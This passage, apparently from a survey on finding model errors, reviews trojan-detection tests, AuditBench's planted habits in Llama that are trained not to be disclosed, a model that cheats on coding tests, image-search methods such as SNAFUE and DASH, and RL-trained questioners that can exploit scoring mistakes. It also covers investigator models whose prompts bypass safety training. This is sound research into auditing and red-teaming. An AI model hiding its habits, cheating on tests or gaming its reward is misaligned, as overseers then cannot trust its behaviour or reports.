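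Casper and colleagues first tested 16 *saliency* tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the label. Even when the pictures already contained a patch trigger, most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking where the patch was.

They then tested nine tools that don't need a picture with the trigger. These start with the wrong label and create or choose images that push the network towards it. For each tool, 100 people looked at the resulting images and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage who chose correctly. The averages for each type of trigger are calculated from the results for the individual trojans.

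| What people saw | All 12 | Patches | Styles | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that most activate the wrong label's output | 37 | 62 | 6 | 45 |
| Patches optimised pixel by pixel | 30 | 48 | 18 | 25 |
| Patches from an adjusted image generator | 47 | 51 | 12 | 80 |
| Patches from a retrained image generator | 42 | 42 | 13 | 71 |
| Real pictures chosen for their similarity to such patches | 39 | 29 | 10 | 77 |
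| Images from all nine tools | 49 | 58 | 8 | 81 |

The other four tools averaged between 12 and 24 per cent. The results for objects are encouraging, but the task was much easier than a real search. The tools were given the wrong label to work back from, and people chose from eight options that included the right answer. Someone examining an ordinary classifier would have 1,000 labels to check and no list of possible triggers. The tools also needed people to interpret the images. When CLIP did this instead, its average confidence in the right trigger was at most 21 per cent for any tool.

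*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) asked entrants to name four secret objects that the same network had learned to mislabel, this time without a list of options. Two of the five entries named all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two named three, and one named only the spoon. One entry also beat the old 49 per cent record on the 12 known trojans, though styles were still hard to identify. Both entries that named all four objects compared the trojaned network with a clean one. That comparison is rarely possible for a natural error, because other networks trained on the same photographs may well share it.

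Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended this kind of test to language models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each combining one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, with one of two ways of planting it and one of two ways of training the model not to disclose it. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to question each version and make ten guesses at its habit. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined the tested model's internal representations did worse.

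These habits are not misreadings, but the study shows that how hard they are to find depends heavily on how they were planted. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their habits from documents describing them. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the same habits from sample conversations and had been trained more strongly not to admit them.

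Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because the training that plants them tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, built a detector on the assumption that a planted backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, which need not be true of a natural shortcut. In other respects planted faults are harder to find, because the trigger can be unrelated to the output. If a fork triggers the label "cicada", thinking about insects will never suggest the trigger, whereas a person might well guess that a classifier associates shovels with snow. Planted faults can also be trained to stay hidden, unlike natural errors.

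A scanner's success at finding planted backdoors is weak evidence that it will find those that arise without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for the second kind in 56 downloaded models. Existing scanners, designed mainly for planted backdoors, found at most 65, while the researchers' own detectors found 315, with at least one in every model. Those counts depend on the researchers' definition of a backdoor, and some triggers may be patterns that rarely occur unless somebody adds them.

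### People and models as finders

Users found the number-comparison and car-wash errors unaided, which is evidence against the claim that people need other models to find such errors. Collectively, users run a far larger test than any laboratory could, and they check the answers themselves. But they can only catch mistakes they recognise, and both of these questions are short, with answers that most people can check at a glance. A wrong answer about an unfamiliar drug might pass unnoticed many times. We therefore can't tell from these well-known cases what share of such errors people find.

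Small groups can also find errors deliberately. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method that prompts testers to check a model's abilities one by one. In one study, people new to the task tested a leading model that compared pairs of questions. Within two hours, they found bugs that they rated as significant. A language model helped by suggesting words to fill in their test sentences.

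Comparing such studies is risky. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) reports that people working with a language model found 0.83 failures a minute, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in earlier work with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest, another model-assisted tool. Differences between the studies in the target models or in what counted as a failure could account for the gaps.

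In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison by using the same target model throughout. Workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages for the target, a strong question-answering model, and other workers checked whether each question and answer were valid. Some writers could ask an assistant model to suggest questions. Writers in every row below except the first earned a bonus for each valid question that the target got wrong.

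| Help for the writer | Questions that exposed an error | Time per error |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no bonus | 0.63% | 3.2 hours |
| None | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| Assistant trained on ordinary questions | 2.25% | 58 minutes |
| Assistant trained on questions written to fool earlier models | 3.09% | 41 minutes |
| The same, with suggested answers too | 5.63% | 16 minutes |
| The same, using suggestions the target did worst on | 9.46% | 11 minutes |

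With the best help, people found errors about seven times as fast as they did alone. Much of that gain came from training the assistant on questions that people had devised to fool models, and from researchers trying its suggestions on the target model in advance, rather than from the assistant's own ability to spot weaknesses. With about 2,000 questions in each condition, the assistant trained on ordinary questions added only about eight errors to the 37 that people found alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The study has no condition in which the assistant worked alone, so it shows that models help people search but not that models can replace people.

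For images, *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) reports that people found nearly twice as many failures with a tool that based each new search on the failures already found as with a version that did not adapt. The comparison therefore measures the value of following up on failures, not the value of having a model in the tool.

People and models may also find different errors. *PROBE* (2026) compares the software bugs that coding agents find with a reference set of bugs from human maintainers. For the typical type of bug, a run of the agent GPT-5.6 Luna was 6.3 times as likely to find a bug that another Luna run had found as one from the human set. Different models also tended to find and miss the same bugs. If Luna missed a bug from the reference set in all nine of its runs, another model had a 5 per cent chance of finding it, but if Luna found it every time, the chance was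 87 per cent. This agreement may partly reflect that some bugs are easier to find than others, and the pattern may not carry over from software bugs to natural adversarial examples. If it does, adding a person to the search would recover more of the first model's misses than adding a second model would.

### Noticing, explaining and mapping an error

How much other models contribute also depends on whether "finding" an error means noticing one case or working out which inputs cause it. Users noticed the 9.11 error, but a few screenshots could not show which other numbers caused the same mistake. Finding those numbers did not require a second model either, since a short program can write thousands of decimal comparisons and mark the answers. Other cases of the car-wash error are harder to find because each new errand needs its own unstated requirement, and a person or a model has to confirm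 that there is one right answer.

Other models are most useful for finding explanations when there is too much for people to read. Transluce needed one to label Llama's neurons, while Sandoval could study the effect of the prompt's format with Llama alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigator can have a good clue and still miss the explanation. One of their models wrote more and more enthusiastically as a conversation went on. The investigator received summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy. In another case, a tool picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a clue that the model cheated on coding tests. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked for cheating.

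## Searching image collections with the help of other models

Adversarial filtering needs labelled photographs, because the labels show which of a classifier's answers are wrong. Most photographs on the web have no reliable label, and nobody could check billions of them by hand. Other models can narrow such a collection to the pictures most likely to expose an error, so people need to check only those.

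### Labelling only the disagreements

When two classifiers give different labels to a picture that has only one correct label, at least one classifier is wrong. *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses this to find errors. Its maximum discrepancy competition runs two classifiers over a pool of unlabelled pictures and shows people only those on which the two labels differ most.

To measure how much two labels differ, they used WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. Each link in the tree has a weight, and the distance between labels *a* and *b* is the sum of the weights along the shortest path between them:

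*d*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*e*), where *w*(*e*) ∝ 2⁻ˡ

Here *l* is the depth of the upper end of link *e*, so the weight halves with each step down the tree. A drake and an American coot, both water birds, are 0.0037 apart, while a fountain and a church are 0.0859 apart, about 23 times as far. The weights make the search favour gross confusions over disagreements about similar species.

Wang and colleagues tested 11 ImageNet classifiers on 168,000 Flickr photographs they had collected for the same 200 classes as ImageNet-A. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they considered only the pictures on which both were at least 80 per cent confident, and took the 30 with the largest distance between the two predictions. This gave 1,650 pictures, about 1 per cent of the pool. Five graduate students then judged whether each picture contained what one classifier had named, and whether it contained what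 the other had named, which is much easier than choosing from 1,000 labels.

Of the pictures that people checked, one classifier was right and the other wrong on 53.5 per cent, and both were wrong on 13.6 per cent. At least one classifier was therefore confidently wrong on two thirds of them. On the remaining third, both classifiers were right because the picture contained both of the things they named, such as guacamole in a mortar. Some of the errors came from familiar shortcuts, such as reporting a snorkel because the scene was underwater, or a toaster because there was toast.

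The number of pictures people have to check does not depend on the size of the pool. A pool of 168 million photographs would still produce 1,650, and adding a twelfth classifier would produce only 330 more. The results rank classifiers against one another, but Wang and colleagues stress that the ranking doesn't measure any classifier's absolute accuracy.

The method cannot find errors that the classifiers share, which is its main weakness. Wang and colleagues counted 3,149 pictures in ImageNet-A, or 42 per cent of the set, to which two of their classifiers gave the same wrong label. A competition between those two would never show these pictures to a person, however large the pool. A third classifier would help only if it did not make the same mistake. Natural adversarial examples tend to transfer between models, so searching by disagreement works worst on the errors that most need explaining.

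### Pasting one photograph into another

A pool of photographs may also lack the combination of objects that causes an error. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) creates such combinations by pasting one photograph into another. Its method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), looks for a small picture that makes a network mislabel almost any photograph of a given class when pasted into it. For example, pasting a picture of a cat onto a photograph of a photocopier made a ResNet-18 label the photocopier a printer.

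Trying every possible picture on every class would take too long, so SNAFUE starts with artificial ones. It adjusts the inputs and internal activations of an image generator until the generator produces patches that make the ResNet-18 label photocopiers as printers wherever the patches are placed. An additional classifier discourages patches that just look like printers. SNAFUE then runs the ten best patches and 265,457 real pictures through the network and records the representation of each just before the final layer. It selects the 300 real pictures whose representations are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any to which the network assigns a high probability of "printer". Finally, it pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of photocopiers and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in "printer".

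Researchers had previously found nine such attacks on ImageNet networks by interpreting the network and then experimenting by hand. SNAFUE found working pictures for all nine without human help. Casper and colleagues then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, pairing each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 real pictures SNAFUE selected, 3,451 (6.9 per cent) worked at least half the time. The researchers also pasted in pieces cut from photographs of the wrong class, such as part of a real printer, and 10.4 per cent of those worked. SNAFUE's pictures, which showed unrelated things, were about two thirds as likely to work.

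SNAFUE did much worse on unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make a classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, because a driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for something else could kill someone. Only one of the 1,000 pictures worked at least half the time. For 87 of the 100 pairs, some picture worked on at least one photograph, but that took only one success in 500 attempts, since each pair had ten pictures, each tried on 50 photographs.

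Many of the successful pictures had an obvious theme. Pictures of young children made the network mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle, presumably because children often appear with tricycles in the training data. Other themes are harder to explain, such as the black and white birds that produced the label "killer whale" or the parallel lines that produced "spatula". Casper and colleagues suggest that the network represents each of these themes in nearly the same way as the object it was mistaken for. Some sets of pictures had no clear theme, or had several. Those that made the network mistake one breed of reddish-brown dog for another had brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass in common, any of which could have been responsible.

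A pasted image is a borderline case of a natural adversarial example. Both photographs are real, and a person can easily see a photocopier with a picture of a cat stuck on it. But somebody has modified the image, and a square photograph floating over a machine is not a realistic scene. The pasted square covers about 15 per cent of the image, so it may hide part of the object that the network uses to identify it. The result is best treated as a prediction that the network will also mislabel unmodified photographs of cats sitting on photocopiers. Confirming it would require finding such photographs, and searching a very large collection can help with that.

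### How DASH searches for absent objects

Vision-language models sometimes report an object that isn't in the picture, an error called *object hallucination*. In *DASH* (2025), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein describe an automatic search for real photographs that cause this error repeatedly. They ask the target model whether a photograph contains a given object and look for cases where it wrongly answers "yes". They use other models to choose where to look, generate example images, retrieve similar photographs and check the answers.

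For each object, the search has five steps.

1. The language model Llama-3.1-70B writes 50 descriptions of scenes that often go with the object but contain neither the object nor any part of it.
2. An image generator draws each description, and the method adjusts the drawing until the target model reports the object while a separate object detector does not.
3. Each drawing serves as a query to ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, and the search retrieves the 20 most similar photographs. It keeps those on which the target answers "yes" and the detector's confidence in the object is at most 10 per cent.
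4. For each photograph kept, the search retrieves 50 more like it and applies the same test.
5. The method removes near-duplicates and groups the successful photographs into clusters by visual similarity.

Augustin and colleagues call the version with optimised drawings DASH-OPT. A simpler version, DASH-LLM, skips the second step and uses the written descriptions as queries.

The second step uses a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into a picture guided by text. Let *C* stand for the inputs to the generator, namely the noise and two encodings of the description, and let *q*(*C*) be the picture it draws. The method changes *C* to reduce the sum of two losses:

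*L*(*C*) = *L*_vlm(*q*(*C*)) + *L*_det(*q*(*C*))

The first loss, *L*_vlm, falls as the target becomes more likely to answer "yes". With this loss alone, the easiest solution would be to draw the object. The second loss, *L*_det, prevents that because it rises with the detector's confidence that the object is there. The lowest total comes from a picture for which the target answers "yes" but the detector doesn't detect the object. The method makes 25 adjustments and keeps the best picture. This takes about 50 seconds on one high-end graphics processor when the target is PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model from Google. At that speed, 50 drawings for each of 380 objects take about 11 days.

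An optimised drawing might fool the target through some artificial detail that no photograph contains. The method limits this risk by changing only the generator's inputs, never individual pixels. The drawing is used only to retrieve photographs, and the search discards any that do not also fool the target.

### What a language model's guesses miss

Augustin and colleagues ran the search on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model, using 380 objects from four standard image collections. They found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images in total. For PaliGemma, searching with the written descriptions found 99,300 images, and searching with the optimised drawings found 221,700.

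The optimised drawings also led to a different kind of error. One of Llama's descriptions for "leopard" was of cracks and fissures in a rock, a plausible leopard habitat. Optimising the drawing added beads, which the description hadn't mentioned. The search then found real photographs of beads in which PaliGemma reported a leopard. A language model asked what often appears with leopards would be unlikely to suggest beads, because the two don't appear together. The beads may resemble a leopard's spots, but the photographs don't show which property of the beads causes the error.

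A similar process turned a description of scented lotions on a shelf into a picture of someone shopping for bath bombs. PaliGemma wrongly detects a bathtub in real photographs of bath bombs. It also detects a sausage in photographs of baobab trees, an apple in those of colourful wellington boots, and a hockey puck in those of stacked oranges. The written descriptions mostly led to errors one might have guessed, such as a fireboat in pictures of police using water cannon.

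PaliGemma's errors involving ptarmigans, which are grouse-like birds, give the clearest clue to a cause. The model wrongly detected ptarmigans in many photographs of mountains with no bird in them. Several mountains in the United States are called Ptarmigan Peak, so captions in the training data may have paired the word with mountain scenery. Augustin and colleagues checked some of the misread mountains and found that they had different names. If this explanation is right, PaliGemma associates the word with mountains in general, not just those called Ptarmigan Peak.

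The number of images is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a search has found, because each success brings in up to 50 similar photographs. For the ptarmigan, optimisation increased the number of images more than eightfold, from 613 to 5,079, but only tripled the number of clusters, from 7 to 21. In a search for Baumkuchen, a German layered cake, with one of the LLaVA-NeXT models, the number of images rose only from 3,028 to 3,428, while the number of clusters rose from 17 to 40. The new clusters included photographs of fountain pens and wooden kitchen utensils. Some clusters may share a cause, as several groups of mountain scenes probably do, so even the number of clusters may overstate the number of weaknesses.

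Augustin and colleagues sorted the objects in OpenImages, one of the four collections, by how often they appear in it. The rarer the object, the easier it was to find photographs that fooled PaliGemma. PaliGemma had trained on a similar question about these same photographs, so its errors probably reflect how many examples of each object it had seen. Both LLaVA-NeXT models showed the same pattern although they had not trained on OpenImages, perhaps because objects that are rare there are also rare elsewhere.

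For several of the misread photographs, Augustin and colleagues looked up the most similar pictures in COCO's training set (80,000 pictures) and Objects365 (1.7 million). PaliGemma answered correctly on all of these similar pictures. Testing it on either collection would not have revealed those errors, although both include apples and many other objects from the search.

### What the search gets wrong and what it cannot reach

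DASH relies on its detector to establish that an object is absent. Augustin and colleagues checked the detector by hand on ten random images for each object, taken from the optimised search on PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2 per cent of the images, so PaliGemma's answer of "yes" was correct. Another 7.8 per cent were ambiguous, such as a distant building that could have been a barn. The remaining 87 per cent were clear errors by PaliGemma. But the sample gives every object equal weight, while some objects contributed thousands of images and others few, so the share of real errors in the whole collection could be higher or lower.

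Most of the detector's mistakes came from a few objects. It missed mountain bikes that were very small in the frame, and pots and taps in plain view. It did not recognise coloured eggs as eggs, or plush and cartoon mice as mice. The search is meant to find this sort of blind spot in the target, but it also finds the detector's. It looks for pictures where the target reports the object and the detector does not, and a picture that only the detector gets wrong meets that condition.

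DASH can also be seen as a search by disagreement, with the detector as the second model, and it shares the weakness of the maximum discrepancy competition. If beads had also made the detector report a leopard, the search would have rejected every photograph of them. The human check cannot measure how often this happens, because it covered only images that the detector had accepted. Researchers could estimate it by having people check photographs that the detector rejected and count those without the object. A second detector with different training data would recover some of the lost errors.

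The retrieval step can also miss errors, because ReLAION-5B's search index measures similarity with embeddings from a version of CLIP. If the target's error depends on a detail that those embeddings leave out, the 20 retrieved photographs may share the drawing's subject but not the detail. The target would then answer correctly, and the search would drop a real weakness. This is a realistic concern, since *NaturalBench* reports many pairs of photographs that CLIP could not match to the right captions. Retrieving with a second kind of embedding, or with the target model's own, would show how much the search misses. SNAFUE retrieves with the target's own representations, although it searches a far smaller collection.

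The collection itself matters too, since the web probably has few pictures like those from a warehouse camera or a hospital scanner.

DASH also looks for only one kind of error. Augustin and colleagues tried the reverse task, finding photographs in which the model overlooks an object. They asked a language model to describe busy everyday scenes with the object off to one side. They found some clusters, but the detector was less reliable for this task, and they concluded that a larger search would need a different detector. They also expected less benefit from such a search, because photographs that contain a given object are much rarer than photographs that don't.

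### Transfer and the DASH-B test

To find out whether the errors were specific to the three target models, Augustin and colleagues showed the photographs to seven other vision-language models, including some with different image encoders and language models. Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision reported absent objects least often, but each still did so for some photographs. The two sometimes failed on different photographs. Qwen wrongly reported an anglerfish and an electric ray where Llama did not, and Llama wrongly reported a concertina and a pipette where Qwen did not.

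Augustin and colleagues built a test, DASH-B, from photographs that fooled both of these models. They chose 70 objects, and two people confirmed that the object in question was absent from each photograph. The test has 1,341 of these photographs, 3 to 50 per object, and the same number from Flickr in which the object is clearly visible. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores 50 per cent.

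Augustin and colleagues made DASH-B because POPE, a widely used test of object hallucination, had become too easy and too noisy. POPE takes its answers from COCO's annotations, which don't list everything in a picture. PaliGemma answered "yes" to 137 of POPE's 4,500 questions about supposedly absent objects. When the researchers checked the pictures for those 137 questions, they found that the object was present in 35 cases and its presence was ambiguous in 31, so nearly half of the supposed errors were not clear errors.

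These are some of the results, in percentages. The last two columns show how often each model answered correctly on DASH-B when the object was absent and when it was present.

| Model | POPE | DASH-B | Object absent | Object present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 86.3 | 77.0 | 95.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.6 | 77.5 | 57.3 | 97.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 90.8 | 74.1 | 50.3 | 97.8 |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9 | 71.4 | 44.8 | 98.0 |
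| PaliGemma-3B | 87.2 | 62.0 | 26.4 | 97.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 87.6 | 53.7 | 10.4 | 96.9 |

Nearly all the differences come from photographs without the object. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest POPE score in the table and the highest DASH-B score, so a good result on the older test is weak evidence that a model resists these errors. Larger models aren't always better either, since the 78-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 did worse than the 26-billion version.

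The scores of PaliGemma and LLaVA-NeXT are biased downwards because the search targeted those models. The results leave out Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision because the photographs without the object were chosen so that both models fail on all of them. For the other models, the scores show how often they are also fooled by photographs that fooled at least three systems. Like scores on ImageNet-A, these scores don't measure how often a model errs in ordinary use.

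The project's leaderboard lists 18 models, all released by early 2025, so it doesn't cover the systems of late 2026. Some of this year's research on hallucination still relies on the older tests. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses POPE, along with CHAIR, which compares the objects mentioned in a model's captions with COCO's annotations. *DreamRealm* (2026) uses six tests, none of them DASH-B, and one also counts a mention as a hallucination if it matches no annotated object. Such a test would penalize a model for correctly mentioning an object that the annotators left out.

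*DO-Bench* (2026) takes a more controlled approach to the same yes-or-no question. It separates two causes of wrong answers: overlooking what is in the picture and being swayed by context. It tests for the first by concentrating the visual evidence for an object the model has overlooked and checking whether the model then reports it. It tests for the second by strengthening the context in steps, so that the object seems more or less expected, and measuring whether the answer stays the same. Larger models and better image encoders often improved results on the first test, but context could still override what was in the picture, and the size of this effect varied widely between model families. That fits the DASH-B results, where most models almost always recognise an object that is present but often report one that isn't. However, *DO-Bench* only tests contexts that researchers have chosen,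 which are unlikely to include unexpected ones such as beads for leopards.

### Training on the errors

Augustin and colleagues also used the photographs to train PaliGemma further. For each object, they took 200 photographs that the model had wrongly answered "yes" to and labeled them "no". They added 400 photographs that did contain the object so that the model would still recognize it. They kept one whole cluster per object out of the training to test whether the improvement extended to new kinds of photograph.

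They trained two versions. For photographs containing the object, the first used only images retrieved from the web. The second used pictures from the Objects365 training set for the objects that came from that collection. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Web photographs only | With Objects365 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen clusters, object absent | 0.0 | 77.7 | 57.6 |
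| AMBER, questions about existence | 93.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| R-Bench | 79.9 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| VQAv2, general questions about images | 83.1 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Object present, average of three collections | 81.1 | 76.0 | 85.1 |
| Object present, Objects365 only | 69.0 | 56.6 | 73.0 |

The starting score of zero is guaranteed, because the search kept only photographs that PaliGemma misread. The rise to 77.7 per cent is hard to interpret, because a model that always answered "no" would score 100. The first version did shift somewhat towards answering "no", as it recognised fewer of the objects that were present. Augustin and colleagues suggest this happened because the web photographs showed each object prominently, whereas Objects365 often shows it small and among other things.

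The second version is better evidence of real learning. It answered correctly on 57.6 per cent of the unseen clusters and also recognised more of the objects that were present. A general shift towards answering "no" could not produce both results. Some of the gain on Objects365 probably comes from training on pictures from the same source, but recognition of present objects also rose on the other two collections, from 90.0 to 93.4 per cent on ImageNet and from 84.0 to 88.8 per cent on COCO.

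This is a much larger improvement than Hendrycks and colleagues achieved by training on ImageNet-A, where accuracy on the remaining pictures stayed below 2 per cent. Augustin and colleagues had hundreds of photographs per object, while Hendrycks and colleagues had about 30 per class. The model errors that Augustin and colleagues found also came in clusters that may share causes, and their task was easier, with two possible answers instead of 200.

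On DASH-B, the second version answered correctly for 45.9 per cent of the photographs without the object, up from 26.4 per cent. It is unclear whether training made PaliGemma better or worse at recognising objects that were present. Its score on these was 90.0 per cent after training, but the score before training is 86.4 per cent in one published table and 97.7 per cent in another.

The training data also left out many errors of the kind that DASH-B contains. To make sure that the object was absent from the training photographs, Augustin and colleagues kept only those on which both Llama and Qwen answered "no", whereas DASH-B consists of photographs on which versions of the same two models answered "yes". PaliGemma therefore trained mostly on mistakes that stronger models did not make.

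## Training one model to find another's errors

DASH searches with fixed models, so an error found for one object doesn't affect the search for the next. Other researchers train the searching model so that each error it finds helps it find more. However, training also rewards the model for exploiting any mistake in how its results are scored.

### A questioner, a target and a verifier

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train one vision-language model to ask questions that another gets wrong. The first model, the questioner, writes questions about a photograph, usually two, taking the first question into account when it writes the second. The target model, whose parameters stay frozen, answers them. A third, larger model, the verifier, then judges whether each question is valid and each answer is right. A valid question is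 grammatical, asks one thing, cannot be answered without the picture and has a single unambiguous answer.

The reward for each question is

*R* = λ_scale(δ_emb + δ_ifreq) · *V* · (1 − *C*) − λ_penalty(1 − *V*)

Here *V* is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, and *C* is 1 if the target answered correctly and 0 if not. The two λs are fixed weights. A valid question that the target answers correctly gets no reward, and an invalid question lowers the reward by λ_penalty.

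The two δ terms reward variety. The method stores the questions that the target has already got wrong. δ_emb is 1 minus the similarity between the embeddings of the new question and the nearest stored question about the same photograph. δ_ifreq is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of stored questions, about any photograph, that begin with the same two tokens. Suppose the target gets a valid question wrong, the nearest stored question has a similarity of 0.7, and four stored questions share its opening. The question earns (1 − 0.7) + 1/(1 + 4) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, before scaling. An exact repeat would have a similarity of 1, and five stored questions would share its opening, so it would earn only 1/6, or about 0.17.

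The questioner writes several sets of questions for the same photograph. Training then makes sets with above-average rewards for that group more probable, and sets with below-average rewards less probable. A further penalty keeps the questioner from becoming too different from the original model.

### What the trained questioner found

Jain and colleagues used 1,000 random photographs from COCO's training set and three target models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was the verifier during training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a model from outside the family, judged the finished questions. In the main comparison, the same 3-billion-parameter model was both the target and the starting point for the questioner.

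| Questioner | Valid questions | Valid questions the target failed | Variety of openings | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 |
| Fine-tuned on questions from existing tests | 83.9% | 37.0% | 0.23 | 99 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 0.19 | 103 |
| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 0.30 | 107 |
| Trained with the reward | 83.4% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with the reward | 86.7% | 50.7% | 0.57 | 109 |

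Expert iteration runs for five rounds, each time fine-tuning the questioner on questions that the verifier confirmed the target had failed. ConMe instead prompts the questioner twice, without training it, and includes the target's first answers in the second prompt.

Stronger target models failed less often, and a better questioner helped most against them. The 8-billion-parameter target failed 29.4 per cent of valid questions from the small questioner and 39.0 per cent of those from a 7-billion-parameter questioner.

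Questions about signs, logos and labels stayed difficult for all three target models. On traffic signs, for example, the failure rate was 59.6 per cent for the smallest model, 48.6 per cent for the middle one and 40.7 per cent for the largest. Other weaknesses mostly disappeared in the largest model. Its failure rate on spotting fine differences was 12.2 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for the smallest.

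To produce these skill categories, one model listed the abilities each question required, software clustered the lists, and a language model named the clusters. The names include "waveform recognition" and "table row extraction", which are surprising for a collection of everyday photographs, so some labels probably fit loosely. The categories also describe what a question is about, not what in the picture misled the model. "Logo recognition", for example, is much less specific than the finding that beads make PaliGemma report a leopard.

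The reward-trained questioners covered 11 skills that no other method did, including damage detection and hierarchical reasoning, and the target failed about half of those questions. They missed six skills that other methods covered, but the target's average failure rate on those was only 27.6 per cent. Training does find the harder weaknesses, as Jain and colleagues infer from this, but that is almost inevitable because the questioners get little reward for questions the target usually answers correctly.

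### What 75 per cent agreement implies

Jain and colleagues also had five people judge each sampled question and answer. These judges agreed with Gemini on validity in 80 per cent of 2,000 cases, and on whether the target had failed in 75 per cent of 1,200, which the researchers describe as strong agreement.

The validity figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemini accepted about 83 per cent of the trained questioner's questions. If people accepted the same share at random, they would still agree with Gemini about 72 per cent of the time.

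For failures, Gemini and the human judges would agree about 50 per cent of the time by chance, so 75 per cent is a clearer improvement. But they still disagreed on a quarter of the verdicts. If they disagreed as often on the trained questioner's results, its rate of 47.6 per cent could be anywhere from about 23 to 73 per cent by human judgement. It would stay near 47.6 per cent only if Gemini wrongly reported failures about as often as it missed them.

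The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the rates, provided that Gemini makes similar mistakes on every method's questions. That might not hold if training steers the questioner towards questions that automatic judges get wrong. One model gave the rewards and another gave the final scores, so only mistakes common to both would inflate the result. Jain and colleagues report that their human study confirms the gains, though the overall agreement rates alone could not establish this.

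### Whether the search settles on a few weaknesses

A questioner could score well by repeatedly exploiting one reliable weakness, so a higher failure rate can come from a worse search. When Jain and colleagues removed both variety terms from the reward, the target failed 66.7 per cent of valid questions, far more than with the full reward. But the variety of openings fell to 0.16, because the questioner had settled on a few templates such as "How many". Restoring only one of the terms, δ_emb, lowered the failure rate to 56.5 per cent but hardly increased the variety of openings.

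With the full reward, questions about quantities were common early in training and then declined, while questions about anomalies appeared late. Spatial questions produced errors throughout.

The variety scores overstate the method's advantage, however, because the reward counts a question's first two tokens and the score measures the variety of its first two words. The number of skills covered is a more independent measure, and the method's advantage on it is inconsistent. Jain and colleagues compared their method with expert iteration on six pairings of questioner and target. The trained questioner covered more skills in three pairings, the same number in one and fewer in two, though it raised the failure rate in all six.

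### Investigators for language models

Transluce, the laboratory that built Monitor, trains *investigator* models to do the same job for text. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) treats the search as a problem of inference: given a behaviour, which prompts probably led to it? By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt *x* given a response *y* is

*p*(*x* | *y*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*)

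The first factor is how common the prompt is, and the second is how likely the target is to give that response to it. In principle, this formula favours ordinary prompts, because a strange string of symbols would have a tiny first factor even if its second were large.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, researchers first train a model in reverse, to produce prompts from responses. They then use reinforcement learning to make its prompts more likely to cause a target behaviour, and a further step to keep them diverse. The paper reports that the resulting models found prompts that caused hallucinations and other aberrant behaviour, and others that bypassed safety training.

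Reinforcement learning works badly when the behaviour is very rare. If a prompt causes it once in 50,000 answers, a hundred samples will almost certainly not include it. The investigator then gets a reward of zero, just as it would for a prompt that never causes the behaviour, so it has nothing to learn from.

### The propensity bound

Transluce's solution is the *propensity bound*. Neil Chowdhury, one of its developers, announced it in June 2025 as a variational lower bound on the probability of a behaviour. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the bound uses samples from a separate *proposal model* to give the investigator a smoother reward.

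The standard bound of this type is easiest to follow if the proposal model writes only answers that show the behaviour. Let *P* be the probability that the target shows the behaviour in response to a given prompt. For an answer *y*, let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the target writes it and *q*(*y*) the probability that the proposal model does. Then

log *P* ≥ average over *y* from *q* of [log *p*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*)]

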